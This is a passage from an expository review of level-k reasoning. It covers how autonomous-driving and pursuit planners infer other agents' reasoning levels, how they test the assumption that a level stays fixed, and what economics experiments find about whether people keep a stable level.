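An even belief over two levels has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain belief has none. The expected information gain from an action is the current entropy minus the average entropy after seeing the response. Suppose that when A nudges, a level-1 driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.1. If A starts with an even belief, either response leaves it 90 percent sure of one level. This lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, so nudging gains 0.53 bits, while staying in lane gains nothing.

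The planner adds this gain to the car's ordinary reward as a bonus, with a weight that shrinks as the belief becomes more certain. A planner that could compute the best action for every belief it might later hold would not need the bonus, because its calculation would already include the benefit of learning. But that calculation takes far too long, so Tian and colleagues search over fixed sequences of eight actions, half a second apart. A fixed sequence cannot respond to anything the car learns along the way, so without the bonus the search would assign no value to learning. The planner also limits the total risk of a collision over the sequence to 5 percent, and it replans eight times a second on a laptop.

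The planner infers the other driver's precision λ together with the level, and assumes both stay constant during the interaction. In simulated merges, it nudged toward a level-1 driver, identified the level quickly and merged sooner than the same planner without the bonus. When a level-2 driver approached from behind, it nudged, inferred that the driver would not give way and yielded. Fisac and colleagues' leader-follower planner began a dangerous merge in the same situation.

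Probing saved time but doesn't seem to have made the merges much safer. In 100 simulations for each combination of level and precision, the planners with and without the bonus both avoided collisions and deadlocks more than 95 percent of the time. Both had a belief over levels and limited risk, which probably accounts for most of their safety.

Ten people also drove against the planners in a simulator. Both planners that tracked levels were safer than the leader-follower planner. Probing reduced the car's reward in the first few steps, but the car then completed the merge more efficiently. The planner classified roughly 60 percent of the participants as level-1, though that figure depends on whether its assumed reward function was right for them. The model also does not account for a driver who notices that the car is testing them and therefore refuses to brake.

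*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) applies the same combination of level-based reasoning and active learning to lane changes. Its planner adapts which states and actions it considers, so it can run in real time in a realistic driving simulator.

### Playing one level above the likeliest

Guan and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no planning during the encounter:

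1. For each level the opponent might have, multiply together the probabilities of all the movements seen so far, or only those in a recent window.
2. Pick the level with the largest product, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate.
3. Play one level above it, or the agent's own highest level if that is lower.

If every level starts out equally likely, the first two steps pick the most probable level under Bayes' rule. The probabilities in step 1 have to account for the wind, because in this game an agent sees only where its opponent ends up, and a gust may have pushed the opponent off its chosen heading. The rule also cannot identify every opponent's level. An agent whose capacity is level 5 has worked out its opponent's policies only up to level 4, so it would mistake a level-6 opponent for a lower-level one.

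Guan and colleagues call this a dynamic level model, but the agent changes only its own level and assumes that its opponent's is constant. In one simulated game, both sides used the rule, so each wrongly assumed that the other's level was constant. Their levels swung widely at first and then settled.

Acting on the most likely level can lower an agent's expected payoff because it ignores the rest of the belief. Suppose A believes that B is level-2 with probability b = 0.4. Level 1 is more likely, and the best response to a level-1 driver is to go. But p is 0.42, so going gives A an expected payoff of −2.46, while yielding gives 0.42. A driver who follows this rule goes whenever b is below 1/2, although going is better than yielding only when b is below 1/7.

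The best response to a belief may also be an action that no level in the hierarchy would choose. Suppose A can creep forward slowly, which earns 0.8 whatever B does. Going is best against a level-1 driver, where it earns 1.7, and yielding is best against a level-2 driver, where it earns 0.9. But when b is 0.3, going earns −1.42 and yielding earns 0.34, so creeping is best. A library that contains only the best response to each level would not include creeping.

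### Learning from reward which policy to use

A planner can also learn which policy to use from the results, without estimating a level. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with level estimation in a larger version of the drone pursuit. Two pursuers work as a team on a 25 by 25 grid for up to 100 steps. One flies above the buildings and sees a wide area. The other flies low with a narrower view, and only it can catch the evader. The evader tries to reach a destination that the pursuers don't know, and obstacles often hide the evader from one or both of them.

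Kalanther and colleagues used reinforcement learning to build a library of nine pursuit policies, one for each evader level from 0 to 8. A policy used from the start of an encounter against the evader it was trained for had a win rate on average 32 percent higher than those of the other policies, so choosing the right policy at the start matters in this game.

In each test, the evader's level was random and stayed the same to the end. At every step, a selector could switch the pursuers to any of the nine policies. The study compared three selectors:

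- **Offline classifier.** A neural network learns to recognise the evader's level from encounters in which the pursuers never switch policies. During play, it uses the policy paired with the level it thinks most likely.
- **On-policy classifier.** This network does the same job but learns from encounters in which it chose the policies itself, so its training data include the effects of its own switching.
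- **Reward-trained selector.** This network learns by reinforcement learning which policy to pick, with a reward for catching the evader. It never has to name a level.

The reward-trained selector's average return was 11.2 percent higher than the on-policy classifier's and 19.8 percent higher than the offline classifier's.

Part of the difference comes from how well the classifiers identified the evader. The offline classifier became less accurate after about five steps, probably because its own switching had produced situations unlike its training data. Kalanther and colleagues had the same problem in 2025, when a classifier that was 98 percent accurate in training took time to recognise the evader in play. In their study, when the pursuers began with the wrong policy, switching raised the win rate from 3 to 28 percent in one case and from 10 to 18 percent in another. When they began with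 the right policy, the win rate stayed at 80 percent in one case and fell from 60 to 45 percent in the other.

In the 2026 study, the on-policy classifier generally became more accurate as the encounter went on, but it still earned less reward than the reward-trained selector. One reason is that a classifier is trained to be right as often as possible, regardless of how serious each mistake is. At the intersection, for example, mistaking a level-2 driver for a level-1 driver risks a crash, while the opposite mistake wastes only a little time.

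The other reason is that the policy trained for a given evader may not be the best one to switch to halfway through an encounter. Late in the encounters, the reward-trained selector picked the policy paired with the evader's true level about one time in nine, no more often than random choice would. The nine policies behaved quite differently from one another in these situations, so the selector was not choosing between near-copies.

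### Why knowing the true level late did not help enough

Kalanther and colleagues tested the second explanation with a delayed oracle. A classifier chose the policies for the first d steps. The oracle then revealed the evader's true level, and the pursuers used the paired policy for the rest of the encounter. The return fell quickly as d increased. With a long enough delay, the pursuers did worse than the reward-trained selector, even though the selector was never told the level.

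Kalanther and colleagues attribute this to each policy having learned from encounters that it played from the beginning. For example, the paired policy might normally send the low pursuer to guard a corridor near the evader's route. If another policy has already taken that pursuer across the map, the paired policy starts from a position it rarely or never reached in training, and it may choose poorly there.

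The oracle test does not fully separate this explanation from a simpler one. With a longer delay, a weaker selector is in charge for longer, so the pursuers may already be in a bad position when they learn the level. If the encounter ends before the level is revealed, the result is just the classifier's. Starting all nine policies from the same mid-encounter situations would be a cleaner test. The reward-trained selector's choices are more direct evidence that the paired policy is often not the best one to continue with.

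Kalanther and colleagues also trained a single policy that chose the pursuers' movements directly, without a library. It did about as well as the reward-trained selector, which needed 60 percent fewer training steps. That figure excludes the steps used to train the library's policies. Most of those steps would be needed anyway, because producing the higher-level evaders requires most of the pursuit policies. But the top two pursuit policies serve only the library, and training them took 40 million steps, as many as were allotted to the single policy in total.

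The results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar opponents, because every evader in the tests came from the set that the selectors had trained against. The pursuers had to infer the evader's level but never faced a new kind of behaviour.

### Levels that behaviour cannot tell apart

If two levels act the same way in every situation the planner sees, the planner cannot tell them apart by observation. This is harmless for level-1 and level-3 drivers in the original intersection game, since both yield.

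Guan and colleagues found something similar in their pursuit game. A level-2 pursuer had trouble identifying a level-3 evader, which they attribute to the fact that policies at high levels give the same action over much of the grid. They argue that picking the wrong high level therefore does little harm, and the nearly equal win rates from level 3 upwards support this.

Inferring another agent's level is of little use if agents of different levels act alike until it is too late to respond. In one of Guan and colleagues' games, a level-3 evader first headed for an exit on the right, and a level-2 pursuer moved to block it. The evader then turned left and reached the other exit before the pursuer could get back.

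*On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, a planner that updates its belief by Bayes' rule eventually predicts the other agent correctly. The other agent must keep one policy throughout, and the planner's starting belief must give that policy some probability. But correct predictions do not guarantee that the belief settles on the true policy. A car that always waits for a gap may predict perfectly that the driver behind will hold speed, but never find out whether that driver would have braked if the car had edged into the lane. Probing addresses this problem by having the car edge over to see how the driver responds.

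Levels can also be hard to tell apart from preferences, such as a dislike of risk. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, estimate both from recorded driving. They start with a guess at the drivers' reward functions, compute the policy for each level, and use Bayes' rule to infer each driver's level, which they assume is constant within a recording. They then adjust the rewards to make the recorded actions more likely, and repeat. The resulting rewards explained real driving better than rewards learned by labelling one driver the leader and the other the follower. This better fit does not show that the inferred levels are correct, because a change in the rewards can make up for an error in the level.

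Bayes' rule does not show when every candidate is wrong. Suppose B ignores A and chooses at random, going half the time, but A still considers only level 1 and level 2. Over 100 days, the numbers of times B goes and yields will differ by about eight on average. A difference of eight gives odds of 43 million to one in favour of one level or the other. If B happens to have yielded more often, A will be almost certain that B is level-1 and will go, expecting to earn 1.7 but earning −3.5 on average.

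Adding a random driver to the candidates fixes this example. Each pair of one Go and one Yield then multiplies the odds of level 1 and of level 2, each against the random driver, by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. But if B alternates between Go and Yield each day, A will also conclude that B is random and will set p to 0.5 every day, although B's next action is entirely predictable.

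## What it means to keep one reasoning model

Every method for inferring an agent's level assumes that the agent has only one, at least while the evidence is being collected. Papers often state this assumption in a single line, but it can mean several things, some much easier to believe than others.

### What stays fixed, and for how long

An agent's reasoning model has four parts that could stay fixed: the level it plays, its capacity (the most steps of reasoning it could carry out), its beliefs about others, and the level-0 behaviour from which its reasoning starts. Each part could stay fixed for one encounter, for repeated encounters with the same partner, across new partners, or across different games. To state the fixed-model assumption exactly, one therefore has to specify which part has the same value at every decision, and over which of these spans.

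Li and colleagues give the clearest formal version of this assumption. They write x for the physical state and σ for the other driver's level. Each time step turns (x, σ) into (x′, σ), so the cars move but the driver's level stays the same. The planner still updates its belief about σ as it watches the driver, and the driver can still react to the planner's car, as any agent with a fixed policy can.

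Some models let the level vary. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) simulates drivers who can pick a new level at every step, but only from levels whose policies were trained in advance. The table shows what several models hold fixed.

| Model | What stays fixed | What can change | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The other driver's level | The planner's belief about that level | One encounter |
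| *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* | Each nearby driver's level and precision λ | The planner's belief about both | One encounter |
| Wang and colleagues | Each driver's level, and its belief that all others are exactly one level lower | Neither | One encounter |
| Guan and colleagues, first method | Both agents' levels and capacities | Each agent's belief about the other's level | One encounter |
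| Guan and colleagues, second method | Both capacities, and the opponent's level as the agent sees it | The agent's own level | One encounter |
| Zhu and colleagues | The other agent's average level | Its level in each round | Repeated encounters with one partner |
| Köprülü and Yıldız | The set of available levels and the policy for each | The level a driver plays | None for the level played |

Most of these models apply the assumption to only one encounter, as Kalanther and colleagues do in their 2026 pursuit game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) applies it for longer, defining a static level as one that an agent chooses once for a whole game, which may have many rounds.

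Planners also rely on the longest span, usually implicitly. The roundabout planner of Tian and colleagues and the lane-changing planner in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* both stop at level 2, because earlier experiments found that people rarely reason more deeply. Those experiments were not about driving, so using them to set the top level for drivers makes sense only if people's depth of reasoning carries over from one kind of game to another.

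### The case for a fixed level

The usual argument for assuming that each agent keeps one reasoning model has four premises: a person's level is a trait, encounters are too short for anyone to revise their level, a constant level lets evidence about it accumulate, and the drawbacks of a more flexible model would outweigh its benefits.

The level a person plays is probably not a trait. Albaba and Yildiz assume that different people have different levels, but add that the greatest depth seen in experiments may depend on the game. Also, a level-2 driver by definition believes the other driver is level-1, and a belief about one particular driver is not much like a trait. The same person might play level 2 against a stranger and level 1 against a neighbour known to be reckless.

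Capacity is a better candidate for a stable trait, since it concerns what a person is able to do. But knowing a person's fixed capacity does very little to help a planner predict their actions. Someone who can reason three steps deep can play any level from 0 to 3, and at the unsignalled intersection those levels include both going and yielding. The single-encounter version of the assumption requires only that a person's level last for several seconds, which is a much weaker requirement than a stable trait.

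Whether several seconds is too short for a revision depends on the encounter. Sarkar and colleagues studied recorded turns that lasted six seconds, and divided each into three decisions. That leaves little time to form a view of the other driver, revise it and act on the revision. Köprülü and Yıldız accept that the assumption may hold early in an interaction, but argue that it cannot describe how drivers later adapt to each other's driving.

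*Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*, a 2019 review by Albaba and Yildiz, describes two people on a collision course in a university corridor. One steps to the right, expecting the other to walk straight on. Albaba and Yildiz argue that level-k suits such people, who have no long history together and may well be wrong about each other. But people in corridors sometimes step to the same side, notice, and both step back. They have probably revised their expectations within a second or two.

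The premise that encounters are short is also in tension with the premise that evidence accumulates. If an encounter lasts long enough for the planner to learn the driver's level, the driver may have time to learn something about the car. Both premises can hold if the planner learns faster than the driver. This is plausible over a few seconds, since some planners update several times a second, but not over a series of mornings.

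If the level is constant, evidence accumulates. An early observation counts as much as the latest one, and the planner can become almost certain of the level. A planner that allows for change remains less certain. If it assumes a 5 percent chance of change between observations, it must always give at least 5 percent probability to the level it thinks less likely.

In the earlier example of a plan that is risky only with a level-2 driver, the safety limit in Li and colleagues' planner would allow the plan only once the probability of level 2 had fallen to 5 percent. If the model includes a 5 percent chance that the driver changes level at each step, that probability stays slightly above 5 percent however long the car watches, so the car can never use the plan.

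The last premise has some support. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, describes unchanging behaviour as a common assumption that is easily violated, especially with people. But it also explains that the assumption is hard to drop, because an agent free to change could do almost anything next. Methods that allow change therefore restrict it. Some require behaviour to settle down eventually or to switch among a few fixed policies, and others give recent observations more weight. According to the survey, many methods based on recursive reasoning, the family that includes level-k, cannot handle change at all.

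In *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems*, Albaba and Yildiz list as a limitation that a level-k agent's assumption about the others' levels does not change during the game. One remedy, which they call dynamic level-k, is for the agent to revise that assumption and switch to the matching policy from a set trained in advance. They consider this only a partial solution because the set stays fixed. They would prefer an agent that could infer a policy outside the set and learn a best response to it during the game, but they say this would need new software and hardware.

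The computation needed to relax the assumption that each agent keeps one reasoning model depends on how far it is relaxed. Retraining a policy in the middle of an encounter takes a lot of computation, while adding a small chance that the agent changes its reasoning model to Bayes' rule takes almost none.

Tests of fixed-level planners reveal little about either drawback, because the simulated opponents usually do keep one reasoning model. The lane-changing planner in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* was tested in traffic that did not follow level-k policies, which is a harder test than most. But the simulated drivers were willing to yield to a nearby car in half of the tests and unwilling in the other half, and none was set up to switch during a test.

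### A driver who goes ten times and then yields

Suppose A again meets B at the intersection every morning, and at first thinks B is equally likely to be a level-1 driver, who goes with probability 0.1, or a level-2 driver, who goes with probability 0.9. This time B goes on each of the first ten mornings and then starts to yield. As before, A should go only when b, the probability it assigns to B being level-2, is below 1/7, or when the odds that B is level-2 are below 1 to 6.

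If A assumes a fixed level, the odds after ten Goes are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Each yield divides them by nine, so after n yields they are

9¹⁰ / 9ⁿ = 9¹⁰⁻ⁿ.

After ten yields the odds are even again, and A should still yield. The eleventh makes them 1 to 9, and A goes the next morning. The delay grows with the length of the record, so after 100 Goes, A would need 101 yields before going.

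Now suppose A allows a 5 percent chance that B changes to the other level before each new morning. If b⁺ is A's belief after seeing what B did today, its belief for tomorrow is

b = 0.95b⁺ + 0.05(1 − b⁺) = 0.05 + 0.9b⁺.

This extra step limits how certain A can become. After ten Goes, b is 0.944, or odds of only 16.9 to 1. The first yield divides those odds by nine, giving 1.88 to 1, or b⁺ = 0.652. Accounting for a possible overnight change then gives b = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.652 = 0.637. The table continues the calculation, with p = 0.1 + 0.8b as the probability that B goes the next morning.

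| Yields so far | Odds of level 2 after the latest action | b⁺ | b for the next morning | p | A's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 0.86 | Yield |
| 1 | 1.88 to 1 | 0.652 | 0.637 | 0.61 | Yield |
| 2 | 0.195 to 1 | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.26 | Yield |
| 3 | 0.027 to 1 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.16 | Go |

A now needs three yields instead of 11. With a fixed level, both drivers would have waited for each other on eight more mornings.

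The opposite change is much more dangerous. Suppose B yields on ten mornings and then starts to go. If A assumes B's level is fixed, A keeps going until ten crashes have cancelled out the evidence from the ten yields. If A allows for change, b rises from 0.056 to 0.363 after the first crash, and A yields the next morning.

But reacting that quickly lowers A's payoff when B has not changed. A level-1 driver goes by mistake one morning in ten, and a single mistake makes A yield the next day. Yielding to a level-1 driver earns A 0.1 on average, while going earns 1.7. Against a driver who stays at level 1 for good, A yields about one morning in nine, and its average payoff falls from 1.7 to about 1.5. If A assumed that B's level was fixed and had seen a long record of yields, it would ignore the mistake. A level-2 driver's mistakes mislead A less often, since three yields in a row have a probability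 of one in a thousand, but they can lead to a crash.

Which planner does better depends on how often drivers change. Going on the eight extra mornings would have raised A's total payoff by about 12.8, enough to offset roughly 70 mornings of false alarms. The looser model could also be the better choice when changes are rarer, because the fixed planner takes longer to react as its record grows. The 5 percent figure is a guess, and a lower one would produce fewer false alarms but a slower response.

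A planner can also follow a change without modelling it. After each informative action, the roundabout planner of Tian and colleagues updates its probability P that the driver is type 2, its term for level-2, by

P′ = (1 − β)P + βI,

where I is 1 if the action matched type 2 and 0 if it matched type 1. The step size β sets how fast old evidence fades. With β = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.5, ten matches with type 2 raise P to 0.83, and five matches with type 1 then bring it below 0.5, where the planner starts to treat the driver as type 1. No record, however long, would make it need more than seven. In the terms that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use to classify methods for changing opponents, this planner forgets, whereas a planner that assumes a fixed level ignores the possibility of change.

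### Changed behaviour without a changed level

Even if A is right to start going, B may have revised a belief rather than changed level. Suppose B is level-2 in the cognitive hierarchy model, and thinks A is level-0 with probability w and otherwise level-1. Level-0 drivers always go and level-1 drivers yield, so B goes as long as w is below 3/14. If B sees A run a red light and w rises from 0.1 to 0.3, B starts to yield but is still level-2. In the plain level-k model, the same change of mind would be a change of level, because a level-2 driver is certain that the other is level-1. Whether B's level has changed can therefore depend on which model the planner uses.

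B's payoffs may have changed too. Suppose B has always thought there was a 10 percent chance that A would go. That is below the threshold of 3/14, so B went. With a child in the back seat, B might count a crash as −100 instead of −10, which lowers the threshold to about 3 percent. B now yields, even though B's level and belief about A haven't changed.

Alternatively, B may not have changed at all, having planned from the start to go for ten mornings and then let A go for the next ten. A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so B would have followed a single policy throughout. Sarkar and colleagues' level-0 drivers are a milder case, since they alternate between waiting and proceeding as the situation changes while their safety aspiration stays the same.

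This possibility makes the fixed-model assumption impossible to refute unless the modeller restricts the policies an agent might have. For any record of actions, some history-dependent policy would have produced it. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* mentions methods that define behaviour as a function of the whole interaction history. Such a method treats B's eleventh morning as more information about a policy that never changed. A planner that considers only two policies, one for each level, has to treat that morning as either an error or a change.

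Conversely, an agent can change level without visibly acting differently. At the intersection, level-1 and level-3 drivers both yield, so A could not tell if B moved from one level to the other. Sankar and Han's highway planner could not detect a move between level 0 and level 2 either, because drivers at those levels behave much alike there. Even levels that usually differ can look the same for part of an encounter. At a roundabout, Tian and colleagues' two driver types may act alike while the cars are far apart, so the planner uses a neural network to identify situations where they would act differently, and learns only from those.

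A different game may distinguish levels that look the same at the intersection. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, a level-1 player guesses 33.3 and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. But a difference in someone's level between the two games is evidence of a change only if that person would otherwise play both at the same level. This version of the assumption requires the level to stay fixed for the longest time, and it is the least certain.

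Asking people what they expect the other to do gives more direct evidence. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does something similar with language models. It estimates depth separately from a model's written reasoning and from its action, and checks whether the action is a best response to the model's stated belief. The same check would help with B. If B says A is now more likely to go, and yielding is the best response to that, a revised belief explains the change. If B's stated belief is the same as before, the explanation is more likely to be a new payoff, an error or a plan.

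A car at an intersection cannot ask why another car yields, but it may learn the cause from what happens later. The explanations predict that B will probably yield the next morning, but their predictions differ over the following weeks. If B yields because it believes A has become reckless, several mornings of cautious driving by A may persuade B to go again. If B is taking turns, then on the twenty-first morning B will go whatever A has done, and A will probably go too, because it has seen B yield ten times in a row.

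## Whether people keep the same reasoning level

Economists test whether people keep one reasoning level by having the same person play several games and estimating a level from each. If a level is a lasting trait, the estimates should agree. Whether they do depends on what changes between games, which can be the rules, the opponent, the stakes or only the player's experience.

### Two families of games

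Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, had 116 students at Ohio State University play ten games without learning any results until the end. In one of the four undercutting games, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. The number 4 beats every higher number, 3 beats 4, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 2, and the winner takes $10 from the loser. Against an opponent who picks at random, 4 does best, so a level-1 player picks 4. A level-2 player picks 3 and a level-3 player picks 2, so a single choice is enough to suggest a level. In equilibrium, both players pick 1.

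The other six were two-person guessing games. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a multiplier, and earns more the closer the guess is to the multiplier times the opponent's guess. Suppose a player may guess from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 0.7, while the opponent may guess from 300 to 900 and has a multiplier of 1.3. A level-1 player expects the opponent to guess 600, the middle of the opponent's range, and so guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-2 player expects the opponent to apply the same reasoning to the middle of the player's range, 300, and guess 1.3 × 300 = 390. The level-2 player therefore guesses 0.7 × 390 = 273.

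Georganas and colleagues assigned each person, in each game, the level that made their choices most probable, allowing for errors. The options were levels 0 to 3 and equilibrium play. They then calculated how often a person had the same level in two games, and how often this would happen if levels were drawn at random each time.

| Comparison | Same level (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
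| Two undercutting games | 57.6 | 26.3 |
| Two guessing games | 34.7 | 31.1 |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3 | 29.4 |

In the undercutting games, 39 percent of people had the same level all four times, but only 6 percent had the same level in all six guessing games. A person's level in one family of games did not help predict their level in the other. About half of those who were level-2 in the undercutting games were level-1 in the guessing games, and 16 percent were level-2 again. When two people had different levels in both families, the one with the higher level in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to have the lower level in the guessing games.

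The level-k model may be a poor description of how these students played the guessing games. Only 14 percent of their guesses matched any level's exact prediction, compared with 49 percent in an earlier experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, who used the same type of game but first made people pass a test on working out best responses. Georganas and colleagues also changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that some guesses were best whatever the opponent did. Anyone who was best responding should have switched to one of these guesses, but few people did, and the overall pattern of guesses hardly changed. They conclude that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, and that only some games trigger it.

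### Twenty games with changing payoffs

*Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* (Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, 2024) found even less consistency. In the experiment, 224 students at the University of Valencia played 20 games, four of each of five kinds, again without feedback. For three of the kinds, the researchers did not need to estimate a student's level to check whether it stayed the same.

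One of these was the traveller's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount from 110 to 200, in steps of 10, and both receive the lower claim. The player who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the player who claimed more pays a penalty. The bonus and penalty are either 20 or 80, set separately for each player.

- A level-1 player expects the other to claim at random. Only the player's own bonus matters, and a larger one makes a lower claim worthwhile.
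- A level-2 player claims 10 less than a level-1 opponent would. This is the best choice whether the player's own bonus is 20 or 80, so only the opponent's bonus matters.

Level 3 responds to the same bonus as level 1, level 4 to the same one as level 2, and so on. Someone who keeps one level should therefore respond to only one of the two bonuses. In each of the three kinds of game, only about a fifth of the students behaved as a steady level-1 player would, and almost none as a steady level-2 player would. One of the 224 students fitted level 1 in all three kinds of game, and none fitted level 2. About two-thirds of the students responded to both players' payoffs at least some of the time.

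Confusion does not seem to be the reason. The last two kinds of game included actions that were always worse than another available one, and the students avoided these 92 and 98 percent of the time, even though they were presumably tired by then.

But some people who do keep one level can fail this check. A single careless choice can be enough, and a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model would also fail, because that player expects both level-0 and level-1 opponents and may respond to both bonuses. Cooper and colleagues therefore fitted statistical models in which everyone makes errors. In the main model, they estimated that 11 percent of people keep one level throughout, 46 percent pick a new level for each kind of game but keep it for all four games of that kind, and 43 percent pick a new level for every game. When they gave level-2 players cognitive hierarchy beliefs instead,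 the estimated share of people who change level was slightly higher.

They also tried assuming that everyone keeps one level. The model then fitted worse, and the estimated precision λ fell by more than half, because the model had to treat changes of level as errors. Tian and colleagues' merging planner estimates λ and the level together and assumes both are constant. Such a planner may wrongly treat a driver who changes level as careless.

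### Why the conclusions differ

Both studies found little consistency in people's reasoning levels between different kinds of game. Among games of the same kind, Georganas and colleagues found moderate stability in one family, but Cooper and colleagues found very little.

Players' levels look steady across the undercutting games partly because the games are almost identical. In three of the four, each number corresponds to the same level, so a student who picks 3 every time looks like a steady level-2 player even if the later choices are just habit. Cooper and colleagues instead quadrupled one player's payoff parameter at a time, which gave people a reason to think again.

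The two studies also use different standards. Georganas and colleagues count a 58 percent rate of agreement as stability because it is well above chance. The direct check by Cooper and colleagues requires a person to get the whole pattern of responses right. Once Cooper and colleagues allow for errors, 57 percent of their subjects keep one level within a kind of game (the 11 percent who never change and the 46 percent who change only between kinds). The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, and both suggest that people keep a level longer when less about the game changes.

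### How much measurement error could explain

People make mistakes, so the level an economist infers from a few choices may be wrong, and someone who keeps one level may appear to change. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which each person keeps one level across five kinds of game, and each estimate of that level is right 90 percent of the time. All five estimates are right for 59 percent of people (0.9⁵ = 0.59), so the other 41 percent appear to change level when nobody does. For this reason, they estimated the share of each type in the population instead of classifying individuals.

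The same argument applies to the undercutting games. Suppose everyone kept one level, each estimate was right three-quarters of the time, and mistakes were spread evenly over the other four options. Two estimates for the same person would then agree with probability

0.75² + 0.25² / 4 = 0.578,

which is almost exactly the observed rate. The undercutting results are therefore compatible with perfectly stable levels as well as with moderately stable ones.

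Moderate errors in the estimates cannot explain why levels agreed no better than chance between the two families, since each estimate used four or six games. If people do have a stable level, the estimates from at least one family must contain almost no information about it. That is possible for the guessing games, because so few guesses matched any level. If so, the experiment doesn't show that anybody's reasoning changed. Either way, a level estimated from one family does not help a planner predict the level in the other.

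Errors can also make an unstable level look stable. Georganas and colleagues point out that a level-1 player loses little by deviating from the best guess, so the model allows level-1 players a wide spread of guesses. As a result, it usually classifies random guesses as level-1. Of the 43 people who had the same level in at least four of the six guessing games, 37 were level-1, and some of them may have been guessing at random.

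Georganas and colleagues review older evidence for stable levels, which varies in strength. In 1995, Stahl and Wilson inferred each person's type from nine games and checked it against three others. They called 35 of 48 people stable, but a person passed if the three games gave the original type a probability of at least 15 percent. With six types, an even split would give each about 17 percent, so the test was very lenient. Chong and colleagues found stronger evidence with subjects who played 22 games. A person's average level in the first half explained 37 percent of the variation in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6. Averaging over 11 games removes much of the noise but also any change from one game to the next, so this result supports a stable average but not a constant level. Zhu and colleagues' planning model makes this weaker assumption about other agents.

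### When the opponent or the stakes change

A person can play at a different level against a new opponent without becoming better or worse at reasoning. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) explain that the level economists observe depends on what the person thinks level-0 players do, how deeply the person expects others to reason, and how many steps the person can take. The first two can change with each opponent.

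Georganas and colleagues tested whether people keep the same reasoning level by having each student play every game against three opponents: one picked at random, one with the highest score in the room on a set of reasoning and intelligence quizzes, and one with the lowest. In the undercutting games, students played at higher levels against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer, and more of them chose the equilibrium action. In the guessing games, the opponent made no clear difference. Neither a student's own quiz scores nor their usual level predicted whether they would adjust, so a planner could not easily tell in advance who would.

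People reason more deeply against computer players than against other people, and their levels vary less from game to game. This suggests that levels vary partly because people's guesses about human opponents change. But Cooper and colleagues see no obvious reason for those guesses to change much between games as similar as theirs, and they argue that such changes cannot easily explain their results.

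In *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?*, Jin (2021) separated people who stop reasoning at the limit of their ability from those who stop because of their beliefs about others. The experiment used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and that of the next player around a ring. Jin first observed people's levels when everyone moved at the same time. When players then moved in sequence, responding at the same level took one extra step of reasoning. A person who had stopped at level 2 because of their beliefs could take that step, but a person at the limit of their ability would fail.

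More than half of the level-2 and level-3 players were reasoning at their limit. Scores on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have obvious but wrong answers, supported the distinction between these players and those who could reason more deeply. If drivers are similar, most of those who play at level 2 or 3 could not go deeper on realising that the other driver is more sophisticated than they thought, though they could still drop to a lower level. The rest could move in either direction, and a driver's starting level would not show which group they belong to. Jin warns against inferring either ability or beliefs from levels alone.

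People may also think harder when more is at stake. Cooper and colleagues cite experiments by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta in which depth of reasoning changed with incentives. In their own data, people who changed level were more likely to choose a high one in games where deeper reasoning earned more. Students who scored better on a pattern-recognition test were also more likely to choose a high level. A planner could therefore partly predict the changes, expecting deeper reasoning where it pays more. But these tendencies did not make the students any more consistent.

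### When people play again

*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) reports that several experiments have found that levels rise as people repeat a game, including one by Stahl in 1996 and one by David Gill and Victoria Prowse in 2016. All of these experiments define a person's level by what that person does in a single round.

A player can also appear to move up a level when only the starting point of their reasoning has changed. Suppose that in the second round of Nagel's game of guessing two-thirds of the average, a level-1 player expects others to repeat the first-round average of 36.73 instead of guessing around 50. The player's guess falls from 33.3 to 24.5, which is close to the 22.2 of a level-2 player who still starts from 50. An economist who keeps the level-0 guess at 50 will wrongly conclude that the player moved up a level. Gill and Prowse allowed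 for this by letting beliefs about level-0 players change from round to round.

A higher starting level does not seem to make people adapt better. In *Naivete and Sophistication in Initial and Repeated Play in Games*, Iriberri and Garcia-Pola (2019) had 198 people in Spain play 14 games, each with three actions per player. The subjects got no feedback the first time. They then played the same games again with new opponents, and saw what they and their current opponent had each chosen the first time.

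In the first pass, 60 percent of players followed a simple rule that does not anticipate what others will do. Iriberri and Garcia-Pola include level 1 in this group. Another 36 percent played at level 2. In the second pass, 57 percent ignored the new information and repeated their earlier choices. Another 28 percent best responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and few anticipated that the opponent would adapt too. The level-2 players were about as likely as the simpler players to repeat their choices, and about as likely to adapt.

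This gives some support to planners that assume a fixed policy, since more than half the subjects did not react even when they could see what their opponent had done. However, subjects played each game only once more, and they never learned whether changing or repeating their choice had helped. People who keep losing by repeating the same choice might behave differently.

### Levels defined over whole strategies

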